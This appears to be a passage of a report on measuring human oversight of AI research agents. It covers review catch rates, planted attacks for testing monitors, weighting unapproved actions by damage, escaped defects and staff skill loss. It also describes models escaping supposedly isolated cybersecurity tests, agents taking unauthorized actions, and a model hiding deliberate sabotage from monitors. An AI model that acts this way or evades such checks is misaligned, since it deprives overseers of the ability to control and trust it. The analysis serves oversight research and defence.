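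Anthropic's result also omits how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Suppose 30 of 10,000 changes contain a bug that would cause an incident, and the reviewer catches 10 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other changes, code authors receive about 500 false alarms, and only about one warning in 50 is about such a bug. They would probably start to ignore the warnings. If the false alarm rate were 0.5%, about one warning in six would be about such a bug, and checking them all would easily be worth the time. Some of the false alarms might also point to smaller faults worth fixing.

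According to the analysis, about two thirds of the bugs behind known incidents would get past both people and the automated reviewer. That figure leaves out bugs that have not yet caused an incident. The analysis also concerns a public service, where faults tend to cause crashes or complaints, while a flawed experiment, like the one in the duplicates case, may produce only a plausible number.

### When the reviewer makes the author's mistakes

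The central objection to automated review is that a checker built on the same model as the author may share its blind spots. Anthropic's analysis of past incidents doesn't test this well. The company credits the code in those incidents to its engineers and says Claude catches mistakes they missed, so the result largely measures how well Claude reviews human-written code. Claude now writes most of the code it reviews. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think this code has become about as good as human code since late 2025, but even if it is as good, it can contain different errors.

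A second reading by the same model is still useful. Some errors are slips, such as using the wrong variable once in a long file, and a fresh copy of the model may easily notice them. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made to the agents' papers. A second reading is less useful for errors that come from a misunderstanding, because the copy may share it. If the agent in the duplicates case took text from the test folder because it considered any text in the company's storage suitable for training, a copy of the model could read the log and find nothing wrong.

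Suppose an agent's work contains 60 slips and 40 misunderstandings. A reviewer built on the same model catches nearly all the slips but few of the misunderstandings. A weaker reviewer built on a different model catches half of each, including half of what the first reviewer missed.

| Reviewers | Slips caught | Misunderstandings caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the author's model | 54 | 4 | 58 |
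| Two copies of the author's model | 59 | 4 | 63 |
| The different model | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| One copy of each | 57 | 22 | 79 |

The different model is the worse reviewer on its own, but as a second reviewer it catches 21 more errors, compared with 5 for another copy of the author's model. This supports using different models, provided they make different mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, so they may share some misunderstandings. A developer may also be unwilling to send its research to a competitor, but it could run a model with publicly available weights on its own machines.

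People can also audit a random sample of the work that automated checks passed. An audit can show that a checker often overlooks weak experiments, but it will rarely find a problem that occurs once in a million runs. If people read 300 unflagged transcripts and find no serious problem, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged transcripts contain one they would recognise. But 1% of 50 million transcripts is 500,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would mean reading about 30,000 transcripts, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

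Auditors can lose focus, just as people who answer many permission prompts can, but auditing a few hundred transcripts at least doesn't require them to keep up with everything the agents do.

Planted errors are the better way to test for rare problems, because the company knows how many there are and where. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI already use *synthetic attacks* for this. These are artificial transcripts of the harmful actions a misaligned model might take. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag them but not how often they reach a person, since later filters can discard a flagged transcript. For the whole system,

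catch rate = share flagged × share of those that reach a person × share of those that the person recognises

If a monitor flags 90 of 100 planted transcripts, later filters pass 30 of those 90 to people, and people recognise 24 of the 30, the company could publish a 90% detection rate even though the whole system catches 24%. At Anthropic, the filtering could matter a great deal because few flagged transcripts get through it. Planted transcripts might get through much more often than ordinary ones, because the second review is supposed to keep the most serious cases.

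OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. It recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the time between an attack and its detection, and the results of planted attacks at each stage, including how often human reviewers escalate the ones they see. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, likewise lists the detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent outside testing as requirements for verifying Anthropic's oversight figures.

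All these results depend on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones. A transcript in which an agent deletes a colleague's data tests whether anyone notices obvious damage. It is weak evidence of whether they would notice a problem like the one in the duplicates experiment, where every command looked ordinary and the summary accurately described the chart. A company that wants to know whether its checks would catch a false research result has to plant false results too, with the leaked questions in a folder that has a harmless name.

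## Weighting autonomy by the possible damage

To estimate how much damage agents could do without human approval, a company has to weight each action by the harm a mistake could cause. An agent working overnight might redraw a chart from finished results, then edit the training text for the company's next large model. If nobody approved either action, a simple count of unapproved actions treats them equally. But a mistake in the chart wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, while a mistake in the training text can end up in the model, and the company may have to train it again.

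Computing time is a poor weight for this purpose, because the edit to the training text might take only a second. It makes more sense to start from the system the action affects.

### Seven classes of affected system

AI research has no standard list of such systems, but a company could use seven classes. The grades below assume that an agent makes a serious mistake and nobody catches it at the time.

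| Affected system | Severity | Can people undo it? | Delay before discovery | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated experiment, such as a plotting script or small test | Low | Yes, by running it again | Hours or days | One researcher |
| Shared research code | Medium | Yes, but they must also repeat the experiments that used it | Days or weeks | Every team that uses the code |
| Safety tests | High | They can repeat the test, but the company may have acted on the result | Months, because a broken test can look like a pass | Every model the test covers |
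| Training data and rewards | High | Only by training again | Months, or never | The next model, and later models trained on its output |
| Large training runs | High, mainly in cost | No, the computing time is gone | Hours for a crash, weeks for a bad setting | One model, and the work that had to wait |
| Access and monitoring systems | Very high | They can restore the settings, but perhaps not what agents changed in the meantime | Long, because the alarm may be off | Every agent under those controls, and possibly outsiders |
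| Release | Very high | They can withdraw a hosted model, but not one that people have downloaded | Minutes to months | The public |

A change to training data may deserve more weight than a large training run because its damage can take longer to notice. Severity alone might suggest the opposite order, since a failed run can waste weeks of the cluster's time. But a crashed run is obvious within hours, whereas a model trained on bad data may seem to work well. Safety tests are easy to underrate because their code never becomes part of a model. But if an agent accidentally makes a test for deception too easy, the company could release a model that should have failed.

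An action's class depends on what it affects, so the same code can change class. In the duplicates case, the filter was part of an isolated experiment while the agent trained two small models with it. It moved into the training-data class when colleagues merged it into the recipe for the next large model. The agent's mistake in the lowest class therefore caused damage in one of the highest. A company can let isolated experiments run without approval only if someone checks how an experiment was done before anyone uses its result to justify changing a more important system.

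Splitting one change into ten small edits would distort the weights, just as it distorts review time per change. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose avoid this by examining *contributions*, defined by purpose and effect instead of size. One contribution may include hundreds of commits or simultaneous agent runs. A company could likewise give each contribution one weight, and count it as unapproved if any part went beyond what a person had approved.

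### From grades to weights

A company should multiply the grades to get a weight, rather than add them, because a long delay does more harm when the reach is wide. Suppose a fault spoils one result per team per day. In an isolated experiment, one team notices after a day and loses one result. In shared code that ten teams use, the same fault could go unnoticed for 30 days and spoil 300 results. Adding the 10 teams and 30 days would give only 40. The severity of the damage and how hard it is to undo then raise or lower the weight.

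These weights describe how much damage a mistake could do, not how likely it is. Expected damage depends on both:

expected damage = chance of a serious mistake × damage if it happens

If the weight included the chance of damage, a company could lower its reported risk just by declaring its agents reliable. The company also probably knows less about how often rare mistakes happen than about the damage they would do. Very reliable agents may need less oversight, but the company can report their error rates separately. Readers could then see whether the error rate or the possible damage had changed.

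### The weighted share

The share of launches without approval becomes a weighted share when each action counts in proportion to its weight:

weighted unapproved share = sum of the weights of unapproved actions ÷ sum of the weights of all actions

Suppose agents carry out 990 isolated runs, each with a weight of 1, and make 10 changes to the training pipeline (the software and data that produce the next model), each with a weight of 100. The total weight is 1,990. People approve 50 of the isolated runs and, at first, all 10 pipeline changes. Later they approve only five pipeline changes.

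| | Pipeline changes without approval | Plain share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 of 10 | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94.0% | 940 ÷ 1,990 = 47% |
| Later | 5 of 10 | 945 ÷ 1,000 = 94.5% | 1,440 ÷ 1,990 = 72% |

Half of the most consequential changes now go ahead without a human decision. The unweighted share of changes that do so rises by only half a percentage point, which could easily be dismissed as noise, while the share weighted by possible damage rises by 25 points.

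The weighted share has a serious weakness, though. If staff approve another 500 isolated runs, it falls back to 47%, because 500 runs with a weight of 1 count as much as five changes with a weight of 100. A manager could approve those runs as a batch in a minute. The company would then look as careful as before, even though the five pipeline changes would still have no approval.

### Weights of 10, 100 or 1,000

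An obvious objection is that the weight of 100 is arbitrary. No measurement shows that a pipeline change is 100 times as consequential as an isolated run, and other weights give very different results for the same actions:

| Weight of a pipeline change | Weighted share at first | Weighted share later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 91% |
| 100 | 47% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 54% |

The share rises whichever of the three weights the company uses, so the company would correctly conclude that its control had weakened. The size of the rise means little, because it ranges from 5 to 45 points depending on the weight.

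Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because a different weight can reverse the ranking. Suppose that two companies each have 990 isolated runs and 10 pipeline changes:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated runs without approval | 900 (91%) | 400 (40%) |
| Pipeline changes without approval | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) |
| Weighted share if a pipeline change counts 100 | 50% | 45% |
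| Weighted share if a pipeline change counts 200 | 37% | 47% |

Company Y looks better with a weight of 100 and worse with a weight of 200, and there is no serious argument for choosing one weight over the other. The top two rows show without any weights that Y's practice is more worrying, because most people would rather have an AI run 500 more plotting scripts without approval than make four more unapproved changes to a model's training.

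Reporting each class separately also prevents the cancelling, because approving more isolated runs doesn't affect the figure for pipeline changes. However, seven percentages are harder to follow than one, and a company may draw attention to whichever looks best. Percentages also fluctuate more in small classes, where one approval out of ten moves the figure by ten points, so the company should publish the counts too.

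Separate figures still require judgement, since someone has to decide which class each action belongs to. An unweighted share also involves a judgement, because it gives every action a weight of 1. For an edit to the next model's training data, a weight of 1 is harder to defend than a weight of 100, because it counts the edit the same as making a chart.

On balance, separate figures are better for publication. Inside a company, a weighted share can still help managers notice when to look at the separate figures, provided the company sets the weights in advance and checks whether much higher or lower weights would change the conclusion.

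A company can also correct the weights from experience if it keeps the defect records that Chan and colleagues propose and includes how severe each defect was and how long it took to find. If a company assumed that people find faults in shared code within 10 days, but its records show an average of 40, its weight for shared code is probably about four times too low. This correction works poorly for training data because some faults there may never be found.

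### Independent verification in aviation software

Aviation regulators already require stricter checks on software whose failure would do more damage. Under DO-178C, the main standard for approving software on civil aircraft, engineers first assess what a failure would do to the aircraft and the people on board. The result determines a level from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. For some objectives the standard also requires independence, which, as the engineering software company Ansys explains, means that someone who did not produce the item has to verify it. Rapita Systems, a company in the same field, gives these numbers:

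| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Ansys gives 30 instead of 33 for level A, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Still, the total rises by only nine objectives from level C to level A, while the number that require independence roughly quadruples. Most of the extra strictness at level A therefore comes from requiring someone else to verify the work.

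Aviation also doesn't average across levels, so a manufacturer can't make up for missing verification in level A software by checking the in-flight entertainment software more thoroughly. This is another argument for separate figures. Level E software has no objectives, and an AI company could reasonably treat truly isolated experiments the same way. It would then not have to justify the 940 unapproved runs in the example, and managers could concentrate on the ten pipeline changes.

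The comparison has limits. Engineers grade aircraft software for a known function on a known aircraft, and a certification authority examines the evidence before the software flies. An AI company changes its research code every day and would assign the classes itself. It would also need to decide when an AI reviewer counts as independent. A second copy of the agent's model might satisfy the wording of a rule requiring independent review despite having the same blind spots, so for the higher classes the rule should require review by a person or a different model.

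### AI use in high-stakes decisions

An AI system may shape a decision even when a person approves every consequential action. Suppose a manager approves a large training run because an agent's memo recommended it. The run counts as approved in both the plain and the weighted share, and neither share measures the agent's influence on the decision.

The survey on high-stakes decisions that Chan and colleagues propose would measure this. It covers categories of decisions such as launching or scaling up training runs, dividing computing power among teams and deploying models. For each decision, researchers would tick everything that applies:

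- AI generated the initial options from which people chose
- AI provided analysis or summarised data that informed the decision
- AI drafted memos or other documents for the decision
- AI made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes
- AI pointed out risks or concerns that changed the decision

They would then rate how crucial the AI system's involvement was and describe how people oversaw it.

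More AI involvement can be good or bad for oversight, so the answers need careful reading. If an AI system pointed out a risk everyone else had missed, it probably improved the decision. If it generated all the options, people may have chosen carefully among them without learning that a better one existed. Adopting a recommendation unchanged is the most ambiguous answer, since it doesn't show how much the manager checked first. The question about oversight is therefore the survey's most useful, and a company should ask for specifics, such as which data the manager looked at without the agent's help.

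Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate. Collecting answers is fairly easy, but a company first has to define which decisions count as high-stakes, and the seven classes could help with that. They also warn that judgements of the AI's importance are subjective, and that the survey doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. They would be more worried if AI use in such decisions and defects in AI-generated work rose together. Because the answers could reveal a company's strategy, they suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

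Surveys also miss decisions that nobody recognises as decisions. Nobody would have filled in a survey about the agent's choice of folder in the duplicates case. A company could partly address this by randomly sampling unapproved actions in the higher classes and having a researcher answer the same questions about them afterwards. The researcher would need the session logs, because nobody had approved those actions.

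### Isolated tests that weren't isolated

Classes and weights are only useful if a company knows which systems an action can affect, and several cases in 2026 showed that developers can be wrong about this. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had reached other organisations' systems, although the developers had meant to isolate the tests from the internet. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an article by a manager at the security company Forescout, attributes these cases to different causes. Some models exploited vulnerabilities to get around the isolation. In other cases, configuration errors had left a route to the internet open, while the models' instructions described a simulation.

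A company that classified such tests by their intended setup would have called them isolated experiments and given them a weight of 1. But the tests actually reached outsiders, which puts them near the top of the scale. Suppose that one of the 940 unapproved isolated runs in the example should have had a weight of 1,000. Correcting that one weight raises the weighted share of unapproved work from 47% to 65%, even though people still approve all ten pipeline changes.

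The error may affect far more than one run, because runs often share an environment. If all 990 runs used the same network with the same open route, they were all in the wrong class, including those in which the agent never tried to leave. With a weight of 1,000 for each, the weighted share would be 95%, rather than the 47% the company would have reported in good faith.

An agent can also do unexpected damage through access it is supposed to have. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave agents a cybersecurity task with internet access and some of their safeguards switched off. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the agents took the 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs,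 and investigators found no resulting harm. As the article notes, the test conditions mean that this is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

The result still helps in deciding how to classify runs, because the other 112 runs had no such actions. Someone who read ten of the 122 runs at random would have had about a 41% chance of seeing no such actions. A few uneventful runs are therefore weak evidence that a low class is correct.

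In October 2026 three US government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance on such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, either on the task or to ensure human oversight. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance advises assessing risks before a run starts and expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

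If a company applied this expectation strictly, it would put every run in the highest class, since any isolation might fail, and the classes would not help it decide where people should spend their time. A more practical rule would be to reserve the lowest class for environments whose isolation the company has recently tested, for example by trying to reach an outside address from within. The guidance also recommends single-use infrastructure for agents and strict lists of permitted network connections, which would make it less likely that one fault affects hundreds of runs.

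The company should also be able to correct a class afterwards, while keeping a record of the original one. If three supposedly isolated runs turn out to have had access to training data, the company should not correct only those three, because other runs in the same environment probably had the same access. Near-misses should count as well. The guidance defines them as events that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

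However, control incidents are too narrow a basis for setting the weights, because the definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent read. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but an edit to the training data can do the same damage whether the agent made it on its own or because an attacker tricked it.

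## What a falling human-review ratio shows

When people spend less time reviewing each AI-produced change, their company may be losing oversight of its agents, or it may be dropping checks it no longer needs. The hypothetical team whose review time fell from 30 minutes per change to 4.5 could be in either position. The two readings make different claims about errors, checks and people:

| | Lost oversight | Justified saving |
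|---|---|---|
| Errors in agents' work | About as many per change as before | Fewer per change |
| Finding the errors | People read less, and automated checks miss much of what they used to find | Automated checks find most of what people used to find |
| The time people save | They use it to produce more changes | They use it to check the work where a mistake would do most damage |
| What people know | They lose the knowledge they need to find errors | They still understand the work well enough to find errors |

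A company can fit one reading in some rows and the other in the rest. For example, its agents might make fewer errors every month while its staff get worse at finding the remaining ones.

### Evidence of lost oversight

The best evidence that checking gets weaker as output grows comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied. The number of changes there tripled, and the share with a written human comment fell by almost half. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviews were therefore approvals that left no sign of careful reading.

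Bug fixes also grew faster than other work there. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 1.8 times as many changes as before but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The extra fixes may repair errors in new AI-written code, or old errors that nobody had time to fix before. Without the company's bug reports, the researchers couldn't tell which.

Human review of agents' work is rarer still in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had reviews only from other agents, and people took part in 16%. Of the human comments, 28% steered an agent instead of reviewing its work. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at AI-generated pull requests that nobody had commented on in popular Python projects. These pull requests made the code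 substantially more complex and added quality problems, but had a limited effect on security vulnerabilities. Projects still merged such changes.

This evidence mostly shows that people are reading less, and only indirectly that more errors get through. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers reversed more changes than before, but reversals didn't become a larger share of all changes. Complex code isn't necessarily wrong either. People may also review AI-written code more carefully when they do review it. After the company set its target, AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for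 AI-generated code than for human-written code. He and colleagues saw no extra rounds, so this may vary between workplaces. A company that reviews fewer changes more thoroughly could miss fewer serious errors than before, provided it picks the right changes.

### Evidence of a justified saving

Anthropic has published the best evidence that agents need less correction. In a June 2026 article, it reported that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

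The company also tested Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and in 64% for its best model in April 2026. The rise between the two models is more informative than either percentage alone, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. For the same reason, the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

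Some evidence also suggests that people save their attention for difficult work. In interviews Anthropic conducted after an August 2025 staff survey, engineers said they generally gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or unimportant, and kept most design decisions for themselves. A low average review time may partly reflect these choices. But many engineers called the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept a "moving target", and Claude has taken on much harder work since.

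The main problem with Anthropic's success rate is that errors researchers overlook can raise it. A session counts as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections, so a session is more likely to count if the researcher misses an error. The judge may notice the error, but it may also miss the same kinds of errors as the agent. Overlooked errors probably don't explain the whole rise in the success rate, because METR's tests, which don't depend on Anthropic's staff, also show rapid gains.

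It is even less certain that people use the time they save for more important checks. Anthropic couldn't tell from its survey whether staff spent that time on more engineering, on reviewing Claude's output or on something outside work.

### Counting escaped defects

The disagreement is easier to test with a formula for the number of errors that get past every check:

escaped defects = changes × defect rate × share missed

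Suppose that 10% of the team's first 100 weekly changes are defective and the checks miss 40% of the defects, so 4 escape. The table shows what could happen when output rises to 800 changes a week. In all three later cases, people spend 4.5 minutes reviewing each change. The share missed is the share of defects that human and automated checks together fail to catch.

| | Changes | Defect rate | Share missed | Escaped defects | Escaped per 100 changes |
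|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 100 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| Later, with more reliable agents | 800 | 5% | 40% | 16 | 2 |
| Later, with better checks as well | 800 | 5% | 10% | 4 | 0.5 |
| Later, with the same agents and worse checks | 800 | 10% | 70% | 56 | 7 |

If the only improvement is more reliable agents, escaped defects per change halve but the total quadruples. To keep the total at 4, the checks would have to catch 36 of the 40 defects, or 90% instead of 60%. Alternatively, the agents' defect rate could fall to 1.25%. Because output grew eightfold, the defect rate multiplied by the share of defects missed has to fall to an eighth of its earlier value.

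Whether the total number of defects or the defect rate matters more depends on where the changes go. If all 800 go into one model, it contains 16 defects instead of 4. If the company instead builds eight models from 100 changes each, each model contains 2 defects, fewer than the old model's 4. The total is probably the better guide for AI research, because changes accumulate in shared code and training recipes that later models reuse.

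Taking the severity of defects into account can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 5 of the first 100 changes and 40 of the later 800 affect the training data for the company's next model. The team has 60 hours a week for review. It could spend an hour on each of the 40 training-data changes, which would leave about a minute and a half for each of the other 760. Suppose the checks then miss 10% of the defects in the training-data changes and 60% of those in the other changes.

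| | Escaped defects in training data | Escaped defects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 5 × 10% × 40% = 0.2 | 95 × 10% × 40% = 3.8 |
| Later, with equal care for every change | 40 × 5% × 40% = 0.8 | 760 × 5% × 40% = 15.2 |
| Later, with most of the time on training data | 40 × 5% × 10% = 0.2 | 760 × 5% × 60% = 22.8 |

By concentrating its review on training data, the team lets through 23 defects a week, almost six times as many as at first, but no more of the most damaging ones. This is the strongest case for calling reduced review a justified saving, though a plain count of escaped defects would make it look like a failure. But the team has to know which changes are dangerous, and the duplicates experiment looked harmless until colleagues used its result to change the training recipe.

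### Errors that past averages don't predict

Average defect rates are a good guide when errors are frequent and mostly unrelated. A hundred engineers make different mistakes at different times, but 800 changes written by copies of one model may all contain errors caused by the same misunderstanding.

Suppose two companies each merge 800 changes a month, and 5% are defective in the long run. At the first, about 40 changes are defective every month. At the second, each month has a 5% chance that a shared misunderstanding makes all 800 changes defective, and otherwise none are. The second company has about a 60% chance of going ten months without a defect. It could then reasonably seem to need less review than the first, even though it would still have a 5% chance of merging 800 defective changes the next month.

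Real errors are rarely grouped this neatly. But when a company switches to a new model, that model starts writing most of the company's code within a day, and the old model's record may no longer apply. If the automated reviewer also runs on the new model, the defect rate and the share of defects it misses can rise together. In the example with 800 changes, if the defect rate doubled from 5% to 10% and the share missed doubled from 40% to 80%, escaped defects would rise from 16 to 64.

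Deliberate errors are harder still to predict. A model trying to sabotage research could put its errors wherever it expected nobody to look, so the danger could be serious even if honest mistakes were rare. A single act of sabotage among 800 changes would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the defect rate. Chan and colleagues propose that companies count incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert research. They warn that the count could be far too low, because such a system might try to avoid detection.

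They also propose *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company instructs a model to sabotage work in an isolated copy of its research environment and measures how many attempts its oversight catches. This estimates the share of attempts that oversight misses, but not how often a model would attempt sabotage unprompted. So even if human review caught almost nothing for a year, a company could still have good reason to keep some of it, as long as its reviewers would recognise sabotage when they saw it.

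### Looking back at defects

A company can only use the formula if it knows its own defect rate and share missed. Chan and colleagues' metric for this is the *oversight effectiveness retrospective*, which follows up AI-generated work to see which defects the checks missed. The company would take random samples of pull requests, analyses of experimental data and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item, it would record:

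- whether a person reviewed it, and how
- how much AI helped with that review
- what defects it had, and how severe they were
- whether the defects came to light during review, after review but before production, or in production

For each level of severity, the company would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find. In the duplicates case, the record might show that a colleague approved the filter's code, and that someone found the leaked test questions five months after the filter went into the training recipe. With enough records like this, the company might learn that its reviewers find most defects in code but few in experiments.

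A rise in the share of work with defects suggests a growing oversight gap. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could also mean the agents' work needs more oversight, if the level of review has stayed the same. But recent work will nearly always look better than older work, because its defects have had less time to surface. By December, people have had eleven months to find faults in changes merged in January, but only one month for those merged in November. A company that counted all known defects could see a steady improvement that wasn't real. It should compare changes at the same age, for example by counting defects found within 90 days of the merge. That limit misses defects found later, so the company also needs a longer period for work such as training data, where defects can take longer to find.

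Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as low to moderate. Researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis, and someone has to record which parts AI produced. Existing checks may also be better at finding human errors than AI errors. Agents would then appear more reliable than they are, and the company might cut review of the work whose defects it is worst at finding.

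### Assigning review depth at random

Comparing defects by level of review can give the wrong answer, because people usually review risky work more carefully. Suppose careful review misses 20% of defects and quick review misses 50%. The company reviews its 100 risky changes carefully and its 700 routine ones quickly.

| | Review | Defects | Escaped defects | Escaped per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
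| 100 risky changes | Careful | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 700 routine changes | Quick | 14 | 7 | 1 |

Reviewers take more care with risky changes, so careful review could look useless even if it helps. Here, carefully reviewed changes have four times the rate of escaped defects. Comparing only changes of similar risk would help, but a company's records rarely capture everything that made a reviewer cautious. He and colleagues faced a similar problem when comparing changes labelled as AI-authored with unlabelled ones. Developers may have used AI more for safer work, so the researchers treat the differences as correlations.

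The company can solve this by choosing at random which changes get a careful review. If half of each group gets one, the results would on average be:

| | Escaped per 100 after quick review | Escaped per 100 after careful review | Defects prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Routine changes | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The company can now see that careful review works and prevents ten times as many escaped defects per risky change as per routine change. That would justify reviewing routine changes less. Chan and colleagues propose retrospectives that use random, and therefore representative, samples of the work but don't randomly assign review depth.

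A company can use blind re-reviews to measure what quick reviews miss while still giving dangerous changes a careful review. One person reviews the change quickly, and a second reviews it carefully before it takes effect, without knowing what the first found. The company then compares their findings.

Suppose the first reader finds 15 errors across a sample of changes, the second finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The first reader found 12 of the 20 errors the second found, which suggests the first reader's catch rate is 60% and the changes contain about 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 errors. Together the readers found 23 different errors, so about two remain. This works only if the readers notice errors independently. Both will tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true catch rate is probably lower than 60%.

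Planted errors avoid that problem, and the company can use them to compare quick and careful review on similar work. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that type is probably between 45% and 75%. Forty would be enough to show that the team in the earlier example isn't reaching the 90% it needs, but not to tell 60% from 65%. Planted errors don't measure how many real errors the agents make, so the company would still need to re-review ordinary work.

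### Loss of skill and understanding

These tests measure what people catch today. If people are losing oversight, they may also catch less in future, because they learned to recognise errors by reading and writing code.

Some Anthropic staff reported this worry in the 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, and in interviews with 53 of them. One said that debugging by hand had meant reading material that didn't solve the problem but helped them understand how the system worked, whereas Claude went straight to the problem. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. One employee worried more about this supervision problem than about losing the skills for their own sake.

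Others were less concerned. One said their skills were fading but could come back if they ever needed them. Another thought "getting rusty" was the wrong description, because coding would never return to the way it was. Some deliberately did tasks without Claude to stay in practice. The responses weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't show how common each view is.

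Several engineers compared agents to high-level programming languages, which freed programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. Most programmers then lost their detailed knowledge of how memory works, and software development continued. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a compiler follows exact rules when it translates a program, and Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare. An instruction in English leaves many decisions to the agent, such as where to find more text when a filter removes too much. People can safely forget how a tool works if it rarely makes mistakes, but whether agents have become that reliable is disputed.

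Experiments show more clearly that people understand code less well when AI writes it for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Those who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the students who had used it did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse after the results were adjusted for that head start.

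*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people find errors in code, the skill that matters most for review. The 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and asked the participants, who hadn't been told about this task in advance, to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone than in the code they had written with the chatbot, and finished 20% faster.

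An effect of that size would be small compared with the growth in output. If the team's catch rate fell from 60% to 54%, a difference of about 11%, it would miss about 18 defects a week in its 800 changes instead of 16. The rise from 4 to 16 came entirely from the larger volume. But participants worked on single functions shortly after writing them, with a small AI model. The difference could be much larger in a codebase of millions of lines that agents have been changing for a year.

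Other results are more mixed. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) found that GitHub Copilot improved students' work on existing code without a corresponding improvement in their understanding. After writing code, participants who understood more went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the others, so how people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers extended a program after someone else had added a feature to it, either with or without AI. According to He and colleagues, the experiment found no sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. This suggests that the code may be fine, but that its author misses the knowledge they would have gained by writing it.

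These studies and the experiments by Shen and Tamkin make it fairly likely that people understand a particular piece of code less well when they delegate it. The studies are much weaker evidence that experts lose existing skills, because they cover short tasks, often with students, and don't follow anyone for years. A company could test for lasting loss by measuring every year how well the same staff catch comparable planted errors.

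It could also test understanding directly with the *comprehension audits* that Bodkin and colleagues propose. The people responsible for a piece of research would explain to an independent auditor, at short notice and without AI help, what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. If they would fail audits on a quarter of their work, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, it would take 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried this at an AI company. Knowing how something works doesn't guarantee finding its faults, but a team that can't explain its own experiments is unlikely to notice when one is wrong.

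### Evidence that separates the readings

Each row of the table describes a case where human review per change has fallen. Most of the figures AI companies have published so far, on output, interventions and automated checks, belong in the last column.

| What the company checks | Favours lost oversight | Favours a justified saving | Leaves the matter undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped defects in changes of the same age | Serious defects rise in total | Serious defects stay level or fall in total, and people search as hard as before | Defects fall per change but rise in total, with severity unknown |
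| Planted errors | Checks catch a smaller share than before | Checks catch enough more to make up for the growth in output, including subtle errors | Checks catch nearly all the obvious errors, and nobody planted subtle ones |
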